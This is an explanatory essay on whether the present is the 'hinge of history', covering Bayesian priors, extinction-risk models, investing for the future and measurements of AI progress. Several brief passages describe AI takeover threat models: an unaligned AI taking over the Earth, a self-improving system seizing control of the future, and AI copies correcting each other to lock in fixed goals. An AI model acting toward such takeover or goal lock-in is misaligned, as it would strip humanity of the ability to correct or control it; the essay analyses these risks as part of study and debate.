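People often rightly believe things that had a tiny prior probability. Suppose your lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the newspaper prints your number. The paper misprints one winning number in a thousand, and a misprint is equally likely to show any of the 100 million numbers. The chance of it printing yours by mistake is therefore 1 in 100 billion. The report has a Bayes factor of about 100 billion, so you can be 99.9% sure that you have won.

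Suppose instead that a stranger phones to say that you have won, and that one person in a thousand gets such a call from a swindler. The Bayes factor is at most 1,000, and your chance of having won is only about 1 in 100,000. The prior is the same in both cases, but the call is weaker evidence because many losers get one, while hardly any find their number in the newspaper.

MacAskill makes the same distinction with a deck of cards. Any given order of 52 cards has a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet if you deal out a jumbled deck, you can believe the order you see. If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Both orders are equally improbable in a shuffled deck, but only the perfect one has another plausible explanation. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy". He thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of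 history is fishy too, because bad reasoning could easily lead people to believe it.

In his post, he supposes that people in just one of the past 100 centuries would have had strong-seeming evidence that they lived at the hinge of history. Such evidence would then turn up about 1% of the time when the claim is false. He considers this estimate conservative, given the rise of the world religions, the Reformation and the two world wars. The Bayes factor would therefore be at most 100, enough to raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000.

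People have also made the opposite mistake of failing to recognize a special time. One commenter pointed out that Lucretius, in ancient Rome, and later Isaac Newton noticed many recent inventions and explained them away. Lucretius thought the arts were still developing because the world was young. Newton, according to the commenter, thought comets regularly wiped out intelligent species, so humanity was still catching up. MacAskill answered that such cases show that people sometimes miss a special time, but give no reason to think ours is one.

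### Being early and being influential

We have two kinds of evidence that our position is special. The arguments that this generation will decide the future resemble the phone call, because people could find them convincing even if they were wrong. The evidence that we live before the settlement of space is more like the newspaper, because we can see that humanity lives on one planet, and hardly anyone in a galactic civilisation would have the same experience by mistake.

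This evidence overcomes most of the tiny prior. Suppose that 200 billion people are born before space settlement, about twice as many as have lived so far, and that a trillion trillion people live in all. The prior probability of being one of the 200 billion is 1 in 5 trillion, yet almost everyone accepts that they are. Shlegeris argues that the real surprise is being this early in history. If about a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, being in the most influential generation is only about ten times as surprising as being this early, which we already believe we are.

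Once we know that we are early, the remaining question is whether early people are the influential ones. The Self-Sampling Assumption can't answer it, because the rule concerns where we are in history, not where the influence is. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people all belong to a single generation before space settlement, and that we don't know which one. The 8 billion people alive now are 1 in 25 of the 200 billion, so the chance that ours is the generation is

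10% × 1/25 = 0.4%

Any one of us would then have about a 1 in 2 million chance of being among the million. This is still low, but it is hundreds of billions of times higher than one in a million trillion, and it no longer depends on how many people live after space settlement begins.

MacAskill accepts much of this. He writes in his chapter that anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should also see at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. But he objects that this doesn't single out our own lifetimes. He also thinks such reasons should count as evidence rather than be built into the prior. That choice shouldn't affect the final answer, but it can affect how implausible the hypothesis looks at the start.

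Lewis pressed MacAskill for a final probability, which the chapter doesn't give. In the forum post, MacAskill had put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable". When Lewis asked whether he meant something like 0.1% or one in a million, he said the former. He said that our being so early, living on one planet and growing so fast should together cause an enormous update.

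Lewis replied that going from one in 100 million to 0.1% takes a Bayes factor of about 100,000. This is a thousand times the level MacAskill calls decisive, and it comes from informal considerations, which MacAskill had said could hardly be such strong evidence. Lewis also complained of a "bait-and-switch". People who believe in the hinge of history already know that they live on one planet, but MacAskill leaves this out when he calculates the prior, then finds that the arguments about AI and other dangers can't overcome that prior.

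MacAskill didn't think the charge was entirely fair, but he made small changes to the chapter in response. The disagreement matters because someone who starts at 0.1% needs a further Bayes factor of only about 110 to reach 10%. That is still a demanding standard for arguments about the future, but it is about 100,000 times lower than the 10 million MacAskill requires in his chapter. His other argument against the hypothesis, that influence has grown with knowledge and should keep growing, doesn't depend on the prior.

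### Whether we might be in a simulation

If we take the tiny prior seriously, it counts against our being early at least as much as against our being influential. Shlegeris thinks three main possibilities then remain: humanity has no long future, we are badly confused, or we only seem to be early because we live in a simulation that our descendants or someone else created.

MacAskill's post included a version of the simulation argument, but the chapter gives only his other two arguments. Historians today study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. People in the future might likewise simulate the most influential period of their past far more often than any other. If so, most people who seem to live at that time would be in simulations.

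One commenter put numbers on this by considering three reasons why the present might seem to be the hinge of history. He assumed that each, if true, would certainly make it seem so. The last column repeats his calculation with a lower starting probability that we live in a simulation.

| Why the present seems to be the hinge | Starting probability | Final probability | Final probability if simulation starts at 0.1% |
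|---|---|---|---|
| It is the hinge | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% |
| We are in a simulation | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| The arguments are convincing but wrong | 1% | 9% | 83% |

The impression multiplies all three probabilities by the same factor, so the explanation that starts out most likely stays most likely. The 90% for a simulation therefore depends on the 10% the commenter initially gave it. Another commenter, a software engineer, considered a simulation extraordinarily unlikely, and nobody knows whether a simulated person could have experiences. MacAskill would rather conclude that some of the arguments that we live at the hinge of history are weak.

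Even if most people who seem to live at the hinge are in simulations, their choices may still matter. The researcher Carl Shulman imagines that the real people at the hinge can affect 10^60 future lives, and that later generations simulate them 10^50 times. The simulated people affect only their own lives. If the real people and their copies reason the same way and so make the same choice, nearly all of its effects come from the real people, because 10^60 is ten billion times as large as 10^50.

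## Whether people now have unusual influence over the future

Living early in history gives people unusual influence only if something they do has lasting effects. MacAskill knows of two worldviews on which people now could have such effects. On one, they can decide whether humanity survives, and on the other, what it will value for the rest of its existence.

### The time of perils

In a 1994 passage that MacAskill quotes, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a history that might repeat itself on many planets. Intelligent beings evolve and discover that nature follows laws. This knowledge lets them save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit how they use it and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others destroy themselves. Sagan thought survivors would need to become wiser and settle other planets.

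In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) at 1 in 6 over the next century. He estimates the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000, and attributes almost two-thirds of the total risk to AI systems that don't share human goals. As Mogensen notes, Ord thinks human-made risks first exceeded natural ones when people built nuclear weapons.

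The figure for natural risk has some data behind it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. The estimate is based on the record of past natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered diseases or AI, so the 1 in 6 is a judgement.

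High risk alone wouldn't give people now unusual influence. MacAskill points out that if risk will be even higher later, people living then may have more influence. If risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. And if nobody can reduce the risk, living through it gives people no extra influence.

### How persistent risk shrinks the future

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the problem of lasting risk to challenge people like Ord. He argues that the higher they think the risk is, the harder it is to show that reducing it has enormous value.

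Suppose that every century of human life is equally valuable and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in each. If people survive this century, the number of centuries they can expect, counting this one, is

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to last 1/r centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f lowers the chance of extinction this century by fr. The expected gain is therefore fr × 1/r, or f centuries, whatever the value of r.

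| Risk in every century | Expected centuries if people survive this one | Gain from halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.5 centuries |
| 2% | 50 | 0.5 centuries |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5 centuries |

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, halving this century's risk removes a 10% chance of losing an expected 5 centuries. If the risk is 2%, halving it removes a 1% chance of losing 50. The expected gain is half a century in both cases, and removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century. That is a great deal of human life, but far less than the 10 million centuries for which the Earth may stay habitable.

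Thorstad also tries assumptions that favour his opponents. If people could cut existential risk by a tenth in every future century, and that risk were 20% per century, the gain would still be only five-ninths of the value of one century. If each century is worth more than the one before, the gain is larger, but it increases most for people who think the risk is low.

Ord's position looks much better if the risk is high for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops to a low level s. The gain is then mostly

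fr × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × (1 − s)/s

The three factors are the risk removed now, the chance of surviving the rest of the perilous period, and the expected length of the safe period. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
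| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares humanity facing a risk of extinction to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for a weekend, she has a 64% chance of surviving, and it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) applies similar reasoning to ordinary impatience. It points out that people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but extinction would remove this hedge, so the prospect of it gives them a reason to consume early.

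In the model, the first perilous century also need not be more important than the second. If there are two such centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century, cutting the risk in the century under way by 10% is worth 16 centuries now and 20 in the next century, when only one perilous century remains. There is an 80% chance of reaching the next century, so the later cut is also worth 16 centuries from today's perspective. Even if Ord is right, people in the next century may therefore have as much influence as people in this one.

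### Whether risk will fall

The new technologies that make Ord think risk is high will probably become more powerful, so he and Sagan need a reason to expect safety. Both hope humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks that humanity as a whole could become more patient, prudent and united, even if individual people don't. Thorstad replies that this is too vague to justify a 200-fold drop in risk, from 20% to 0.1%. For example, if a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone on Earth, it would have only 20 times as many people to protect. The comparison is loose, since 20 times as much concern could reduce risk by more or less than a factor of 20, but it shows how large an improvement Ord and Sagan are hoping for.

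Settling other planets would mainly protect people against natural disasters. On Ord's figures, removing every natural risk would lower total existential risk only from about 16.67% to 16.66%. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars, and so could a group that wanted to spread an engineered disease. Distances of many light years might give people time to prepare, but humanity won't be spread that widely for many centuries, and Thorstad's table shows that ending the danger so late would add little value.

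Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a more detailed reason, which is that richer people will pay more for safety. In their model, A is the level of technology and x, between 0 and 1, is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. Then

consumption = Ax

risk ∝ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0

Better technology always increases the risk if x stays the same. But if α = 1 and β = 2, and society halves x while technology doubles, consumption stays the same and the risk falls by half (2 × 1/4 = 1/2). Poor societies would rather have the extra consumption. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so at some point they choose safety. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls.

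If the risk of extinction falls quickly enough, humanity may survive indefinitely. If the risk is 20% this century and halves every century afterwards, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. If it stays at 20%, the chance of surviving even 50 centuries is about 1 in 70,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stopping technological progress wouldn't make people safe if dangerous technologies already exist, because people would face the same risk every year.

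Thorstad criticised an earlier model by Aschenbrenner in which consumption caused the risk, since the dangers that worry Ord come mostly from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new model, in which technology directly increases risk, avoids this criticism. Thorstad's doubt about governments is harder to answer, because the fall in risk depends on a planner who makes the best choice for society, though the planner need not care much about the distant future. Real countries share the benefits of safety with others, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord himself opposes research on deflecting asteroids, because people could use the same methods to steer one towards the Earth.

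But Ord doesn't need to be confident that risk will fall. If there is a 10% chance that two perilous centuries lead to a later risk of 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds about 16 centuries of survival on average. Thorstad's calculations are a good reply to anyone who infers a huge benefit from high risk alone, but they show that the benefit is small only if lasting safety is very unlikely.

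### How values or institutions could become permanent

Thorstad sets aside Bostrom's suggestion that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. Such an entity might also keep its power and values for as long as it liked. This would be lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions for a very long time.

No ruler has kept power permanently so far, because rulers die, their heirs disagree with them and rivals overthrow them. An institution with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year lasts 1,000 years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it needs a yearly risk no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million.

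Software could keep the same goals for much longer than people can, because it doesn't age and can copy its goals exactly. Suppose three copies of an AI system compare their goals once a year, and two matching copies correct any third that differs. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year, two or more will go wrong in the same year about once in 330,000 years. With five copies, a majority will go wrong in the same year about once in 100 million years. But this protects only against independent errors. A flaw in the design, or an argument that persuades every copy, could change all of them at once. The system would also need enough power to stop outsiders from interfering.

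MacAskill associates one scenario with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In it, a single AI system gains power over the future by improving itself, becoming more intelligent than all of humanity combined within days or weeks. What happens to the accessible universe then depends on the system's goals if people fail to control it, or on their own values if they succeed. In Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (2020), MacAskill says that those values could belong to everyone in the world or to a single dictator.

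He also distinguishes there between the claim that almost everything gets settled in one very short period and the claim that this period is now. Knowing how a machine could preserve its goals supports only the claim that such a period may come, and doesn't show when.

How much influence people have now depends more on when lock-in happens than on how fast the world is changing. If it happens in 2050, the people who help choose the lasting values will have enormous influence, whether the economy grows by 2% or 20% that year. If it happens in 2250, people alive now can affect it only indirectly, by preventing extinction before then or by shaping the values of the people who will make the decision. Fast progress can make lock-in happen sooner and leave less time to prepare, but a century of fast progress without lock-in may have no permanent effect.

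### The two considerations MacAskill grants

MacAskill thinks the hinge of history hypothesis gets real support from humanity still living on one planet. A single disaster could kill everyone. Any fortune is also an unusually large share of all wealth. If people settled 100 million stars with economies like ours, its share would be 100 million times smaller. Anyone can also communicate with almost anyone else nearly instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years.

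He doesn't think this is enough to show that people now are among the most influential ever. The yearly chance of an asteroid collision is about 1 in 100 million, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide. A second planet would offer little protection against hostile AI. Humanity may also stay on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even if people spread through the solar system, one group could easily influence the rest, since light crosses the width of the asteroid belt in about an hour.

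He finds today's unusual rate of growth the strongest consideration. If the future depends on a particular invention, such as advanced AI or a terrible weapon, people are more likely to reach it in a century with many inventions than in one with few.

MacAskill's main answer is again that this doesn't single out our own century. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential century is one of the next 100, and each of them is equally likely, the chance that it is ours is only 0.1%. He also cites evidence that growth in the richest countries is already slowing, which would spread the remaining inventions over a longer time.

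This answer depends on how long fast growth lasts. If AI produces most of the remaining inventions within a few decades, the 10% is no longer spread over 100 centuries, and most of it could fall in ours. MacAskill's conclusion is therefore more secure for someone who expects 2% growth than for someone who expects an intelligence explosion, although he uses it partly to argue against expecting one.

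### Whether later people will know better

Besides his argument from priors, MacAskill argues inductively that later people should have more influence over the future than we do, because influence has grown as people have learned more and they will probably keep learning.

MacAskill asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 who wants to do as much good as possible. She believes witches can summon storms and mice arise from piles of straw. She has never heard of the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes, and couldn't do anything about it if she had. She probably also thinks slavery is natural and that women and people of other religions matter less. MacAskill thinks it would be better for her to pass her money on to us than to spend it on her own idea of a good cause.

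He admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear. By then people could have known about some of the risks from new technology, and pioneers of computing such as Alan Turing had already seen possible dangers in AI. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and came to agree about human-caused climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s. The ethics of future populations became a serious field after Parfit's 1984 book. In 1970 people could also do little about the dangers of AI or synthetic biology.

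The same money can achieve more when the person spending it knows more. Suppose you have a 60% chance of choosing the right project, and a later person has an 80% chance. If the right project is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing, passing the money on raises its expected value from 0.6 to 0.8. Passing it on is still better as long as less than a quarter of the value is lost on the way.

Better opportunities can have the same effect. If your best project is worth 1, and a later person has an even chance of finding one worth 2 or one worth 0.5, her expected value is 1.25. If her chance of finding the better one is only 10%, her expected value is 0.65, and spending the money yourself is the better choice.

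The argument that later people will have more influence because they will know more works only if good opportunities don't disappear faster than knowledge grows. Past experience can't settle this, because humanity has not yet gone extinct or locked in its values, so every past generation has had successors who could still affect the outcome. After lock-in, people might know far more than we do but be unable to use that knowledge. MacAskill allows for these possibilities, but he counts them as a reason to discount the future and leaves them out of his definition of influence.

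He does point out a tension in Parfit's views. Parfit thought the next few centuries were decisive, but also that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage. If Parfit was right about ethics, the people making the decisive choices may have badly mistaken values.

### Problems with measuring influence

Mogensen replies that MacAskill mostly compares the present with the past, without showing a steady increase within the past. If influence had been the same in 1600, 1920 and 1970 but were ten times greater today, all of MacAskill's comparisons would be correct, but there would be a single jump and no trend to extend into the future. It would also be odd for MacAskill to rely on such a jump, because it would make our own time special, which he argues from priors is very unlikely.

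MacAskill could partly repair this. Scientific knowledge grew between 1600 and 1920, so at least one cause of influence shows a trend. It is much less clear whether people's ability to affect the distant future grew with it. The European of 1600 might have helped shape a religion or a set of laws, and MacAskill concedes in a footnote that such opportunities may have been an exception.

Another difficulty is that expected good depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. Suppose someone in 1600 could have persuaded midwives to wash their hands. By our beliefs, this would have had a very high expected value, though hardly anyone knew it at the time. MacAskill says his definition uses our probabilities. But then past people's ignorance and moral mistakes don't reduce the good they could have done, and only make them less likely to choose the right action.

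Mogensen suggests a solution, which he credits to a referee and a colleague. To measure a past person's influence, we first ask what she would have done if she had tried to do the most good, given her own beliefs about facts and morality. We then use our beliefs to judge how much good that action would have done. On this definition, someone who would have spent her money on hunting witches had little influence, however many lives she could have saved by spending it on soap.

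MacAskill has more trouble with the distinction between spending and investing. He counts both the growth of a fund and time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, yet he seems to count changing a society's values for centuries as direct spending. Mogensen asks whether money spent recruiting altruists, or time spent making existing altruists more powerful, counts as spending or investment.

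MacAskill defined influence to help longtermists, people who think that effects on the far future matter most, choose between spending resources and investing them. The natural definition of investing, using resources for the sake of a distant benefit, would remove that choice, because nearly everything a longtermist does would count as investing, including work to prevent extinction next year.

Mogensen also objects that we can't tell which of two options is better from a trend in one of them. If the amount of good that people can do by investing has always risen together with the amount they can do by spending, the trend is evidence only that the two are equal today.

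### Spending now or investing for later

Harris gives the example of $1 that grows at 5% a year, after inflation, for 200 years:

1.05^200 ≈ 17,000

An altruist who can wait 200 years would have $17,000 to spend instead of $1. If nothing else differs between the two dates, spending the dollar now is better only if it does more than 17,000 times as much good as a dollar would do then.

We should be careful with such calculations. At 5% a year, $1 million invested in 1600 would have grown about 300-million-fold by 2000, to $300 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. Nobody has a fund like that, because wars, taxes, theft and heirs who want to use the money differently interrupt the growth.

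It also matters whether influence depends on the amount of money or on its share of the world economy. MacAskill calculates that if the fund's return is one percentage point higher than economic growth, its share of the economy rises only about sevenfold in 200 years. The table also includes a 2% annual chance that the fund loses everything or its managers abandon its purpose.

| What influence depends on | Growth in 200 years | Expected growth with a 2% yearly chance of loss |
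|---|---|---|
| Amount of money | 17,000-fold | 300-fold |
| Share of the world economy | 7-fold | 0.13-fold |

For someone who wants to buy medicine for poor people, the amount is probably the better measure, and waiting looks attractive even with the losses. But someone who wants to affect who controls a powerful technology competes with everyone else who wants to control it, so the share may be the better measure for her. Then waiting would be better only if a given share brought about eight times as much influence in 200 years as it does now.

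Extinction risk alone lowers the expected return on investing for the future less than one might expect. With a 20% risk per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving for 200 years, which lowers the expected return on a dollar invested for that long from about $17,000 to $11,000. Lock-in could lower the value of investing much more, because the money might survive but no longer be able to change anything important. Thorstad argues that if high risk lasts, both saving for the future and protecting it lose value, so an altruist may do best to help people alive today.

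No general answer will apply to everyone. MacAskill notes that however influential the present is, a farmer in the Central African Republic can't use the opportunities that a rich donor has.

In a 2021 essay on Common Dreams, the philosopher Peter Singer suggests how to act without knowing whether this is the hinge of history. He worries that people who think the whole future depends on them could justify almost anything, as Lenin and Stalin used Marx's goal of communism to justify their crimes. He therefore prefers ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people now. Helping people escape poverty and get an education, he writes, is as likely as almost anything else to move things in the right direction, and will have been worth doing even if our time isn't special. It's hard to dispute that this help is worthwhile either way, but his claim about its effect on the future needs evidence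 that he doesn't give, since a donor who could prevent an engineered pandemic might do far more for the future than one who builds a school.

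## What current measurements and forecasts of AI progress show

MacAskill once argued that it was wildly improbable for people today to live at the hinge of history, but he now gives such arguments less weight. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, with an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. He had been sceptical because people could live at any time, few times are decisive, and technology has advanced at a steady pace for a century. Forecasters call this kind of reasoning the outside view. He now relies more on the inside view, which means working out how a particular process operates and following its trends.

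### MacAskill's informal track record

MacAskill's main example is Covid. In early 2020 the disease was still rare in most countries, but anyone who took its exponential growth seriously could see that ordinary life would soon change. He thinks people who reason this way, including some in his own circle, were also right about the timing of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He admits that he kept score only informally. He also says that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, mostly don't share his present views.

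Suppose that inside-view forecasters are right 80% of the time on such questions, and outside-view forecasters 40%. Four independent successes would then give a Bayes factor of 2^4, or 16, in favour of trusting the inside-view forecasters. Raising the hinge of history hypothesis from 0.1% to 10% would take a factor of about 110. Even 16 is too high unless MacAskill chose the four questions before he knew the answers, because people easily remember successful predictions and forget the others. The successes also concern trends with plenty of data, and none of them tests whether anyone can tell which century will matter most.

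MacAskill's other reason is that the evidence about AI has improved. When he wrote his sceptical article, nobody had models that did well on tests of machine-learning research, and now several companies do. This is a better reason than the track record because it doesn't require trusting any group of forecasters.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year a model of a given ability needs only about a tenth as much computing power to run, and developers have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on.

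MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, since 2,400% a year is 600 times 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of only about 80, because AI research effort would double every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years.

While AI does only a small share of research, even rapid growth in its contribution hardly changes total research effort. Suppose AI systems do a thousandth as much research as people, and that amount grows 25-fold each year. They would do 2.5% as much as people after one year, 63% after two, and nearly 16 times as much after three.

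To find out how much effort a century in a decade requires, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the formula in which ideas get harder to find. With their values, 4% growth in research effort produces 1.25% growth in technology. To make technology improve ten times as fast, research effort has to jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40% a year:

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

This 620-fold rise is a little over nine doublings. Their cautious scenario covers the decade after AI matches human researchers. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI doesn't set off a loop of self-improvement, but that research effort still grows fivefold a year. AI could therefore follow an ordinary S-curve and still produce a century's worth of progress in a decade, as long as it matches human researchers well before it levels off.

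The weakest part of the argument is the claim that AI will match human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that GPT-4 was trained with about a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent answers. They expect at least one more increase of that size before training runs into bottlenecks, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to produce a good scientist. In the interview, MacAskill accepts that AI could master mathematics and remain far from human level in other sciences, where slow experiments would also hold it back. He also takes political resistance seriously, since governments have prevented human cloning without a world government to enforce a ban.

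### Investment can take off only once

Another reason MacAskill singles out the next five to ten years is that AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If AI took 0.5% of world output and its share doubled every year, it would reach 10% in a little over four years and 100% in under eight. Growth in AI spending would have to slow to the growth rate of the economy well before then.

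Training runs may reach a limit at about the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they run short of power or another resource. At the recent pace of 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years.

According to this argument, the present is special because a slowdown will follow, unless AI has made the whole economy grow faster by then. The argument also implies that if human-level AI hasn't arrived by the mid-2030s, people should become less confident that it will arrive soon. The same reasoning applies to other technologies. Railway building rose from almost nothing to a peak of roughly 7% of British national income in 1847, and that rise could happen only once too. We would expect a surge of investment at the start of an ordinary S-curve.

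### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to place weak and strong models on one scale. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI uses at least four scores for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and other models' scores have a margin of error.

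| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Models not trained to do this improved by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024.

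The figure of 6 depends heavily on where the line starts. GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models that the record rose by only 0.3 points in the following year. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, models without reasoning gained 11 points in one year, which is much closer to 14. Comparing two single models is also unreliable because of the margins of error, but the contrast between models with and without reasoning is less clear than it looks from the headline figures.

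Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more carefully, by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four measures and checking how well each curve predicts later results. The index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks all sped up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, usually predicted best, but other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so the tests can't determine the exact growth rate.

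Progress on the fourth measure, which is based on unusual machine-learning tasks, did not speed up. Models get five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. The three measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can automatically reward a model for correct ones.

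We would see these results if reasoning models had started a new S-curve on top of an older one. Epoch's eight curves don't include an S-curve, and six of them can't slow down at all, so the comparison provides little evidence about a plateau. The shape of the trend also depends on the scale. Progress that is linear on the index becomes exponential if we take the exponential of each score, and ability has no natural unit that would let us decide which version is right.

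### Time horizons and their limits

METR's time horizons use a more natural unit, the time a person needs for a task. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The horizon is usually the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success, but sometimes METR uses 80%.

METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January and found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the older set. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so part of the faster growth came from the choice of tasks.

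A doubling time of 131 days is much shorter than the seven months METR had found for the period since 2019. This counts against a single S-curve, on which doubling times can only get longer. Several overlapping S-curves could still produce shortening doubling times, and so could a scale that measures progress unevenly.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds evidence, in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, that difficulty for AI rises unevenly with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily with length outside this range. Extending the length of tasks AI can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through the easy range between about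 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration in AI progress.

Longer horizons are also much less certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon in hours | 80% horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
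| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |

Between the first and last of these models, the 50% horizon grew about 2.4-fold but the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold, so someone who needs reliable work would have noticed less progress than the better-known 50% figure suggests. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from less than a day's work to more than a week's. To narrow it, METR needs many tasks that take people days and must find out how long people take on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR sometimes skips a model because its capacity is limited.

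In November 2026, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. But models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When they designed AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

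In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than in a benchmark. At 80% success, the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. Data from real work are more relevant to the economy, but employees choose which tasks to give an AI system. If they hand over harder ones as it improves, its measured success can stay flat while its ability grows.

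### How much AI speeds up AI research

The ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion is the ability to improve AI. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the company's shift from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

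These figures measure how much people use AI, which can rise quickly without a similar rise in discoveries. For example, a researcher who gets ten times as much code may run ten times as many experiments that fail.

METR tried to measure the results directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve a recent record. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

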